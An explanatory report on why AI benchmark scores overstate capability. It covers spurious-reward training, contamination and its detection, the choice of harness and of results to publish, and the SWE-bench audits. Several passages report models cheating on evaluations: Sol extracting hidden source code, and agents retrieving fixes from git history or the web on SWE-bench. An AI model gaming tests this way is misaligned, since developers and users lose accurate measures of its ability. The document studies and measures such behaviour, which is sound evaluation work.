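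### Random rewards and Qwen2.5

The best-known dispute about leaked questions in RLVR began with *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the GRPO algorithm and replaced the normal reward with increasingly poor substitutes. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows its surprising gains after 300 training steps.

| Reward | Answers that earned it | Gain on MATH-500, points |
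|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those matching the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those matching the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those matching a label marked as wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, yet they produced a gain almost three quarters as large as the gain from correct rewards. Random and incorrect rewards improved Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 little, and sometimes made them worse.

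A random reward can still change a model because of how GRPO limits each update. It restricts the ratio between a token's new and old probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. Within this range, the increases and decreases in probability caused by random rewards cancel out on average. Outside it, the limit blocks some updates, and the rest tend to move the ratio back towards the range.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the net push is upwards. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, which are both reachable, so it gets no such one-sided push. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does. Shao and colleagues adopted this kind of explanation in their revised paper.

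Identifying which habit raised the score is harder. Shao and colleagues point to code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code in its solution without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code reasoning rose above 90%.

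Code reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain from random rewards. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of answers that used code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points. Raising it to 100% would have added 11.5 points, little more than half of the gain. This estimate is rough because the model may have used code mainly on problems suited to code.

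### The case for recall

Wu and colleagues argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling answers. As described earlier, it completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%. It also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of these truncated problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. From the first 40% of the text, Qwen still completed 39.2% of the problems exactly. Reasoning can't easily account for these results, because the truncated problems lack much of the information needed to solve them.

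The same test suggests that other contests had leaked too. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen completed 42% of the AMC problems and 20% of those from AIME 2024, but none from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release. The test is less reliable when it reveals more of the problem. Given 80%, Qwen completed 17% of the AIME 2025 problems and Llama completed 10%, presumably because the last few words are sometimes easy to guess.

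According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the model's developers had acknowledged that contamination was possible because the MATH training and validation problems are very similar. Wu and colleagues found similar signs of memorisation in the later Qwen3 models.

To test the effect of rewards on problems that could not have leaked, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimal places, so an exact-match reward would almost never pay out. They instead used

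reward = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, for example, an answer of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an answer of 110 earns 0.45.

The researchers trained Qwen on 700 problems and tested it on another 300. With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain. When the researchers inverted the reward, so that worse answers received higher rewards, performance collapsed.

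This fits the idea that random rewards help Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such training switches the model from general reasoning to stored answers. But long decimal arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more ways than contamination. The model may have had no good methods for the arithmetic that random rewards could strengthen.

### Explanations that don't require a leak

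The original model's MATH-500 score may have understated its ability. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues report that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as training with random rewards did. Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a user's question, made the base model perform much worse. Its apparent gains from reinforcement learning mostly restored the performance it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained in this way should at least outperform the base model with worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.

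Xin and colleagues make a related argument about format. In their experiments, about 85% of the total improvement came within the first 15 training steps, when the model was mainly learning how to present its solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on three benchmarks rose from 36.6% to 53.0% with rewards for correct answers and to 51.6% with rewards for format alone. A model that solves a problem but presents the answer wrongly may get no credit, so fixing the format can raise the score without improving the model's mathematics. The answers that gain credit this way could equally be ones the model remembered or ones it worked out.

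When Xin and colleagues added a reward for moderate length, the average reached 56.8%. Most of this gain remained when they turned off GRPO's limit on updates, so rewards for format and length don't depend on the bias described above. The experiment can't show whether random rewards depend on it.

Testing on problems newer than the model is a more direct check for contamination. Xin and colleagues report considerable gains from their format and length reward on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, both released after Qwen2.5. Shao and colleagues found that random and incorrect rewards each raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, while on AIME 2025 the effects of all the substitute rewards ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 4.5. This difference would be expected from contamination, but it is small for a test of 30 problems, where each is worth 3.3 points.

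*Mirage or Method?* (Haoze Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most serious challenge to the recall explanation. It argues that random rewards work when a model is already good at a type of task, whether or not it has seen the questions. It measures this existing ability by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Qwen and Llama both had high pass@k on the Operation category of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge, yet neither model could complete any of the category's truncated questions.

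Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's Operation score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and incorrect rewards raised it to 60.8%. The same rewards raised Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 60.4% to 69.2% and 70.0%, respectively. Contamination is therefore not necessary for spurious rewards to help. Correct rewards raised Qwen's score much further, to 82.4%.

Task fit doesn't predict every result either. Haoze Wu and colleagues also consider the fit strong in the Counterfactual category, but incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores there. Qwen was weak at SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles, yet random rewards raised its score from 1.5% to 10.2%. Format learning might explain that gain, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

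The high score from incorrect rewards had another cause. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked the labels that Shao and colleagues had used. At least 16% of the answers labelled wrong were right, and many had been mislabelled because the checking program failed to recognise an equivalent expression. After these answers were removed, training on wrong labels did no better than rewarding format alone, and the model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data.

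Zhu and Kang also tried random labels, such as arbitrary whole numbers, and the model performed worse than before training. This doesn't refute the random-reward result, because Shao and colleagues rewarded half of all answers at random, whereas a model trained on arbitrary labels is rewarded only if its answer happens to match the label.

There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included MATH-500, but weaker evidence that recall caused most of the 21.4-point gain. Random rewards probably strengthened several existing behaviours, including using the required answer format and recalling known solutions. Training with random rewards on several hundred new problems, similar to MATH-500 in style and difficulty, would separate recall from the other causes much better than arithmetic problems do.

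### Choosing training methods by a leaked benchmark

The MATH-500 leak happened during pre-training, so filtering the reinforcement learning data could not have removed it. It still affected the outer loop, because researchers used MATH-500 scores to decide which training methods worked. Random rewards could raise Qwen's score by 21.4 points, only 7.7 fewer than rewards based on the correct answers, yet a new reward that raised it by 20 points looked like progress.

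Researchers who choose methods this way are partly selecting for recall. If a method elicits memorised solutions well, its developers get a publishable result, and other teams may adopt it for models and tasks where there is nothing to recall. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that a model can improve "at returning an answer without becoming better at solving a new problem."

Shao and colleagues cite ten earlier papers that drew their conclusions mainly from experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They retested two methods, test-time reinforcement learning and training on a single example. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models but often brought no gain on other model families. Some of the other conclusions may still be sound. For instance, correct rewards performed best on MATH-500 and also worked on the new arithmetic problems.

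Training the same model with random rewards would have exposed the problem early, because a useful reward has to produce a larger gain than a random one. Researchers had little reason to try this before 2025 because nobody expected random rewards to help.

### How much exposure during reinforcement learning adds

A leak in pre-training shows little about what happens when test questions enter reinforcement learning. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of exposure, using half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. They added the questions either to supervised fine-tuning, with worked solutions from a stronger model, or to a short GRPO run, in which the model received rewards for its own answers but saw no solutions.

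Adding test questions to the fine-tuning data raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score by 8.8 points, from 38.4% to 47.2%. Adding them to the reinforcement-learning data made no significant difference. After clean fine-tuning, the model averaged 40.5% when the GRPO run contained no test questions and 39.7% when it did. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, contaminated fine-tuning added 7.4 points. It scored 2.2 points higher after reinforcement learning with test questions than without, so a small effect remains possible.

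The difference makes sense because a worked solution contains every step, while a reward only indicates whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose a model solves a test question in 1% of its attempts. A group of eight attempts has only an 8% chance of containing a correct answer. In the other 92% of groups, every reward is 0, so no answer beats the group's average and the model learns nothing from the question. A short run therefore mainly helps with questions the model could already sometimes solve.

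A longer training run could have a larger effect. After 50 passes over the same question, the chance of at least one correct answer rises to 98%, and GRPO can then make that answer more likely. Wang and colleagues' longest run had 156 steps, which they say is far fewer than some advanced open models received. They tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and leaked only half of each benchmark's questions, so their results can't show how much a full leak would raise a large commercial model's scores.

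The ZebraLogic leak provides some evidence from a released model, Olmo 3 Instruct. About half of the benchmark's puzzles had been in the model's reinforcement learning data, but it scored 36.9% in tests by Spiesberger and colleagues, so it had clearly not memorised all of the leaked puzzles. When the researchers fine-tuned it on exact copies of half of the benchmark, with worked solutions, its accuracy on those puzzles rose to 48.4%. Nobody has trained the same model without the leak, so how many points the leak added is unknown.

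### What near-duplicates add

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both halves. Accuracy on a related detective benchmark didn't improve. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning gains reach new questions from the same benchmark but not other tests of the skill. The detective benchmark is a poor check, though, because the model scored close to chance on it.

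The other benchmarks gave different results. Training on near-duplicates of half the MBPP problems raised accuracy by 9 points on that half and 7 points on the other. It also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%, so the model seems to have learned something useful about programming. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

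A further experiment added near-duplicates to fine-tuning data at their estimated real-world rate, about 4 per test question in every 10,000 training examples. At that rate, near-duplicates of half of MuSR raised accuracy on the other half by 10 to 11 points in three models, compared with clean fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the clean model got worse during training. The rate was estimated from MBPP, whose simple exercises are common online, whereas the search found no near-duplicates of MuSR. The result therefore shows what a leak of this size could do, but doesn't measure how much current MuSR scores overstate ability.

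These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning with worked answers. Exact copies produced much smaller gains in the short reinforcement learning runs, so the fine-tuning gains would be a poor estimate of the effect of near-duplicates in an RLVR prompt set.

### Detecting test questions from the finished model

Outsiders who can't inspect the training data have to look for signs of exposure in the model's answers. Older detection methods mostly check whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to a text. This suits pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, which teach a model to reproduce text, but is less suited to reinforcement learning, which teaches it to earn rewards. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also weaken the evidence of earlier contamination that existing tests rely on.

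In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called RL-MIA. They added half of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems to a prompt set of about 46,000 mathematics questions and trained models on it. They also made contaminated and clean sets of two kinds of synthetic logic puzzle. Because they knew which questions each model had trained on, they could measure how well different methods detected those questions.

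The Self-Critique method prompts the model to solve a problem and then to find a different solution. It compares how uncertain the model was about each token in the two answers. If the patterns are very similar, the model may have settled on one rewarded path during training.

Tao and colleagues measured each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen contaminated question above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. Five older methods averaged between 0.44 and 0.59 on the first model and between 0.42 and 0.54 on the second.

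This is a real improvement, but not enough to justify accusing a developer over a particular question. If the scores of contaminated and clean questions follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.70 that wrongly flags 10% of clean questions will find only about 30% of contaminated ones. The individual AIME results are also uncertain because each is based on 15 contaminated and 15 clean problems, which gives the AUC a standard error of roughly 0.09.

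Benchmark questions in reinforcement-learning training sets are harder to detect when the model has already seen them in pre-training. Tao and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on half of the GSM8K test set, which had probably already appeared in its pre-training data. The detection method Self-Critique worked much better on questions that showed weaker signs of earlier exposure. It may therefore perform worst on old public benchmarks, where leaks are most likely.

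Searching the training data is more reliable when the developer publishes it. Few commercial developers release their reinforcement learning data, but the Allen Institute released Olmo 3's, which allowed Spiesberger and colleagues to identify the copies of ZebraLogic questions in it. They warn against concluding that Olmo is unusually contaminated, since that would punish the developer that made the search possible.

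## Choosing the test set-up and the results to publish

A developer can still raise a model's published score after training, because the score depends partly on the harness (the software around the model in a test, including prompts, tools, memory and retry rules), how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. The developer then decides which results to announce. If it makes these choices by looking at the scores, the winner's curse applies again, as it does when somebody reports the best of several prompts.

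### The settings behind a launch table

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the company's flagship model in September 2026, has 17 footnotes, many of them about how the company ran its tests. Where OpenAI tried several amounts of reasoning, it published the best score, "the maximum at any effort". On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to write clean code and avoid needless test files. The instruction resembles one in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and the company says it did not optimise the wording for the test. But the footnote mentions no such instruction for other models, and Astra's score of 64.5% was less than a point from those of three Claude models, so an effect of one point would have changed the order.

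The number of attempts can matter more. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The four-attempt score is useful to someone who can tell which attempt worked, and the single-attempt score to someone who has to accept the first answer. OpenAI published both scores for both models. A company could report a gain of almost 13 points for a new model no better than Sol by comparing the new model's four-attempt score with Sol's single-attempt score.

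These settings can also change at the last minute. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of Astra's launch post. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI has since restored the original figure. The published scores all fit a test of 41 problems, so the initial drop amounted to four problems.

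OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to maximise the score. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, and OpenAI reversed others, so they are weak evidence of deliberate gaming. But they show that a company can find several defensible values for the same table entry within a day.

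### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, reports Astra's results on unpublished games with two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
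|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter adds memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary.

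OpenAI had discovered how much these features mattered when it investigated Sol's low score. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

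The 62.7% score lets readers compare Astra with other models under the same conditions, including on how well it selects what to write down. The 99.9% score measures how well Astra plays with memory features that its customers can also use. A company building a product with those features would learn more from the 99.9% score, but can't compare it with another model's Standard score.

OpenAI's launch table placed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with different settings, but not that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had repeated the mismatched pair. The like-for-like gap is 55 points, compared with 92 in the launch table.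 With memory features for both models, the gap would be about 62 points, based on the nearest available figure for Sol, its 38.3% on the public games. Astra's improvement was very large on any of these comparisons, but the launch table overstated it by at least 30 points.

Reasoning effort made much less difference to the published figure. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed 98.6%, the Provider Adapter score at maximum effort. The final post listed 99.9%, the score at high effort. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the extra 1.3 points may well be luck.

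### When the harness changes the ranking

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects the score more than the choice among leading models does. On SWE-bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a common harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, than in the common one.

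They divide the variance in scores into the effect of the model, the effect of the harness and an interaction between the two, which arises when a harness helps some models more than others. Only the interaction can change a ranking, because a harness that adds ten points to every model leaves the order as it was. The 9.5-point gain therefore doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, though it does show that a company can overtake close rivals by using a better harness than theirs.

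How often this changes the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across harnesses. Its estimates run from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The estimates are uncertain, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.577 for the lower one. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), three models kept the same order in three harness settings on AI research tasks. Random rankings would agree that well one time in 36.

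Models also differ in how much they depend on the harness. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3% with Claude Code and 69.8% with OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than a point. Scores can also depend on how the harness is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Readers often cannot allow for these differences, because coding leaderboards rank entries by model name and, according to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), may leave the harness undisclosed or vary it to maximise each entry's score.

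### Three time horizons for one model

The scoring rule can change a result even more than the harness does. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

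METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. This measures what Sol achieves within the rules, but it understates Sol's ability if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, but this credits Sol for finding answers without doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but it left no data for several informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

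METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A developer free to choose the rule afterwards could use the highest figure to impress customers and the lowest to reassure a regulator, and describe either choice as reasonable. METR had a standard rule and also published the alternatives. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve the post, but METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

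### Which benchmarks appear in the announcement

Developers also choose which benchmarks to announce. Baack and colleagues collected the benchmarks highlighted in press releases and company blogs in 2025, and found that most appeared in only one developer's announcements. Of the 139 releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. The most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements they analysed, and the fifteenth most popular in 16.0%. A customer comparing two announcements will therefore often find few benchmarks in common.

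None of the 231 benchmarks addressed safety, bias or harm. The study left out model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, where developers usually put such results. The Astra post includes a table of alignment tests, most of them OpenAI's own. Baack and colleagues also found 36 benchmarks that a developer had helped create and then used to evaluate its own model. Such tests can be good, but outsiders may struggle to check them. Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's documentation for Astra didn't give the number of items in the internal hallucination test.

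The study can't show how often companies hide bad results, because unpublished ones weren't available. Some of the variety in benchmarks has innocent causes. An image generator and a coding model need different tests, and 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025. Companies also publish some results where their models trail others. OpenAI's table shows Astra at 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, behind Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

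An example shows how much selective reporting could distort a comparison. Suppose five models are equally good, each averaging 70 over ten benchmarks but doing better on some than on others.

| Benchmarks | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | 74 | 72 | 70 | 68 | 66 |
| 2 and 7 | 66 | 74 | 72 | 70 | 68 |
| 3 and 8 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 72 | 70 |
| 4 and 9 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 72 |
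| 5 and 10 | 72 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 74 |

Model A's developer publishes its three best results, from benchmarks 1, 6 and 5. Model A averages 73.3 on them, two points ahead of B and at least four ahead of the others. Because the pattern is the same for every model, every other developer can publish a table that gives its own model the same lead. All five announcements would be accurate, and each would show a different winner. Model A would still come first in its own table if its score on every benchmark were one point lower.

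Researchers in other fields have demonstrated this with real data. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a worthless method that beat the baseline on all twenty reported datasets because the researchers had picked those twenty from a larger collection. It adds that an outsider can hardly tell whether a subset was chosen fairly. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) finds that the distortion can remain significant even as the number of reported datasets grows.

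A measurement by a second party would help readers check a developer's claims, but one is rarely available. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers published results, found that 98.2% of nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one party.

### Bringing out ability and picking a score

Developers have a good reason to look for settings that bring out a model's ability, which is called elicitation, because a test that discards a model's reasoning may underestimate what it can do in ordinary use. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and uses both memory features in ChatGPT and Codex, so the Provider Adapter is close to what a user would have.

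A harness built for the test itself, by contrast, can raise a model's score without helping it on other tasks. The Decoder reports that, in one experiment with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the strategy came from the people who wrote the harness, and it did not help the model in the other game.

For cases between these, it helps to ask whether the developer would have used the same set-up without seeing the scores. Publishing the best result from any effort level fails this test, because a user doesn't know in advance which level will work best on a new task. The purpose of the measurement also matters. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, after OpenAI removed the model's production safeguards. Removing them is appropriate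 for judging how dangerous the model could be, but the version on sale refuses to write such attacks.

If developers mainly correct the errors that hurt their models, their published scores will be too high on average, even when every correction is right. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because Sol's score seemed too low. A team has less reason to search for a setting that made its score too high.

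### How a published score becomes a target

Launch tables usually show the previous model beside the new one, so a published score becomes one that the next model has to beat. Model A's developer, for example, has announced an average of 73.3 on three benchmarks. If luck raised those scores, an equally good successor would average about 70 and look worse. The developer could drop those benchmarks or search for a more favourable set-up. It could also choose training data and checkpoints that raise the three scores, in which case the decision about which scores to publish would have influenced the next model's weights.

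Forlini notes that a high ranking can also help a company recruit researchers. This adds to the commercial pressure. How often developers respond in this way is unknown, because companies rarely publish the targets they give their engineers. ARC Prize tries to limit the pressure by telling developers that its evaluations are not a development tool and releasing a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It can restrict access to its unpublished games, but developers can practise on the public ones as often as they like.

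## How far benchmark scores overstate real-world capability

A model that solves 80% of a coding benchmark's tasks will probably solve a smaller share of a company's own coding tasks, but not necessarily because its developer selected for the score. The gap between scores and usefulness has several causes, and some would exist even if developers never looked at a benchmark while building a model.

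### What can open a gap

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) divides a score much as the earlier example of 50 candidates did, but the division is theoretical and the paper does not measure the gap. It also combines contamination, optimisation for the benchmark and faults in the test into a single bias term. These causes need separate measurements because different observations reveal them.

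| Cause | Observation that would single it out | Role of selection by score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The score falls on fresh questions by about as much as the test's length and the number of candidates predict | Turns luck into overstatement |
| Benchmark-specific skill | The score holds on fresh questions of the same kind but falls on other tests of the same ability | Builds the skill up over many rounds |
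| Contamination | The model can recite test items or their solutions | Not needed, but favours contaminated candidates |
| Broken tests | Experts find correct answers that fail, or wrong answers that pass | Not needed, but favours models that suit the faults |
| Cheating by the model | Logs show the model looking up answers or tampering with the marking, and its score falls when evaluators prevent this | Not needed, but favours models that cheat |
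| Real work differing from test tasks | Experts reject honest work that passes sound tests | Not needed |

A single measurement often captures several causes of inflated scores. For example, a rebuilt test set removes both luck and memorised answers. Researchers have best separated these causes in coding, where they can run the tests, read the model's code and ask project maintainers whether they would use it.

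### The SWE-bench Verified audit

SWE-bench consists of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the original description of a problem and the code from before developers fixed it, then writes changes to the code. The model passes if hidden tests for the fix succeed and the rest of the software still works. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 of these problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and released 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

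OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained in the benchmark. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function called get_annotation, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality beyond what the description asked for. One description mentions a single bug, but its tests check the fixes for three.

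These faults push scores down. If no model could pass the 82 problems, the highest possible score on the full set of 500 would be 83.6%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the full set was flawed, but these 82 problems alone make up 16%. However, the audit covered only problems that a strong model often failed, so it would mostly miss tests lax enough to pass a wrong patch. It therefore can't show whether faulty tests lowered or raised the overall score.

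OpenAI also found signs of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not in the description, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem over 15 turns. For some tasks, every model could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word.

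The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points of GPT-5.2's score. The total effect of contamination could be smaller, because lucky guesses could explain some of these passes, or larger, because memory may also have helped on problems with fair tests. OpenAI concludes that further gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. This is plausible near the top of the scale, where few fair problems remain unsolved. It doesn't follow for earlier gains, and OpenAI says the benchmark was at first a strong signal of progress.

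### The SWE-bench Pro audit

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents investigated each one, a researcher judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five software engineers also reviewed every flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. The estimates differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lax to catch an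 incomplete solution. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two estimates fall to 23% and 25%.

Lax tests raise scores, while strict tests and vague descriptions lower them. Even so, the best model must have passed some tasks with strict tests or vague descriptions. By the engineers' count, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 65.9%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least 14.4 points came from broken tasks. Lax tests were the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, so at least 5 of those points came from tasks whose faults should have made them harder to pass. By the agents' lower counts, the figure is still at least 3.6 points. The model may have passed these tasks by guessing what the tests required, remembering the original solution or looking it up.

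### Answers found during the test

Most software projects use Git, a program that records every change to the code. If evaluators leave later changes in that record, an agent can easily look up the real fix there. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in November 2025 that users of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had caught agents doing this.

NIST used language models to search its own logs for cheating, based on a list of known risks for each benchmark. It found models that read newer versions of the code on GitHub or installed them with a package manager. The minimum rates NIST reports are small. Cheating produced a successful solution in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs and at least 0.3% of its logs for Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

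Cursor, which sells a coding tool, found a far higher rate in a newer model. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that an AI agent audited Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of them. The two results concern different models and benchmarks, and they show that the cheating rate in one evaluation is a poor predictor of the rate in another.

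Even if the 63% is accurate, the model might have solved many of those tasks without retrieval. A model that scored 80% with that rate of retrieval could score anywhere from 30% to 80% without it. Cursor therefore removed access to the history and restricted the internet, and the score dropped sharply. The drop is better evidence of how much retrieval had added, although restricting the internet may also have removed documentation that a programmer would normally use.

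Another way to detect cheating is to set tasks that can't be solved honestly, so that any pass reveals it. NIST describes work at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that did this with impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. The rate could be much lower on ordinary tasks, where honest work can succeed.

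Cheating can also mislead developers choosing between versions of a model. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which the model's SWE-bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend to about 64%, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Staff traced the jump to the model finding existing solutions in the code's history and on the web. A developer who kept the highest-scoring checkpoint would have kept this one. This jump was large enough to arouse suspicion, but a developer could easily mistake a gain of 1 or 2 points from the same behaviour for progress.

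### From passing tests to usable code

A patch can pass fair tests without cheating and still not be good enough to use. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches by five models from mid-2024 to late 2025. The patches came from 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks in three projects. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

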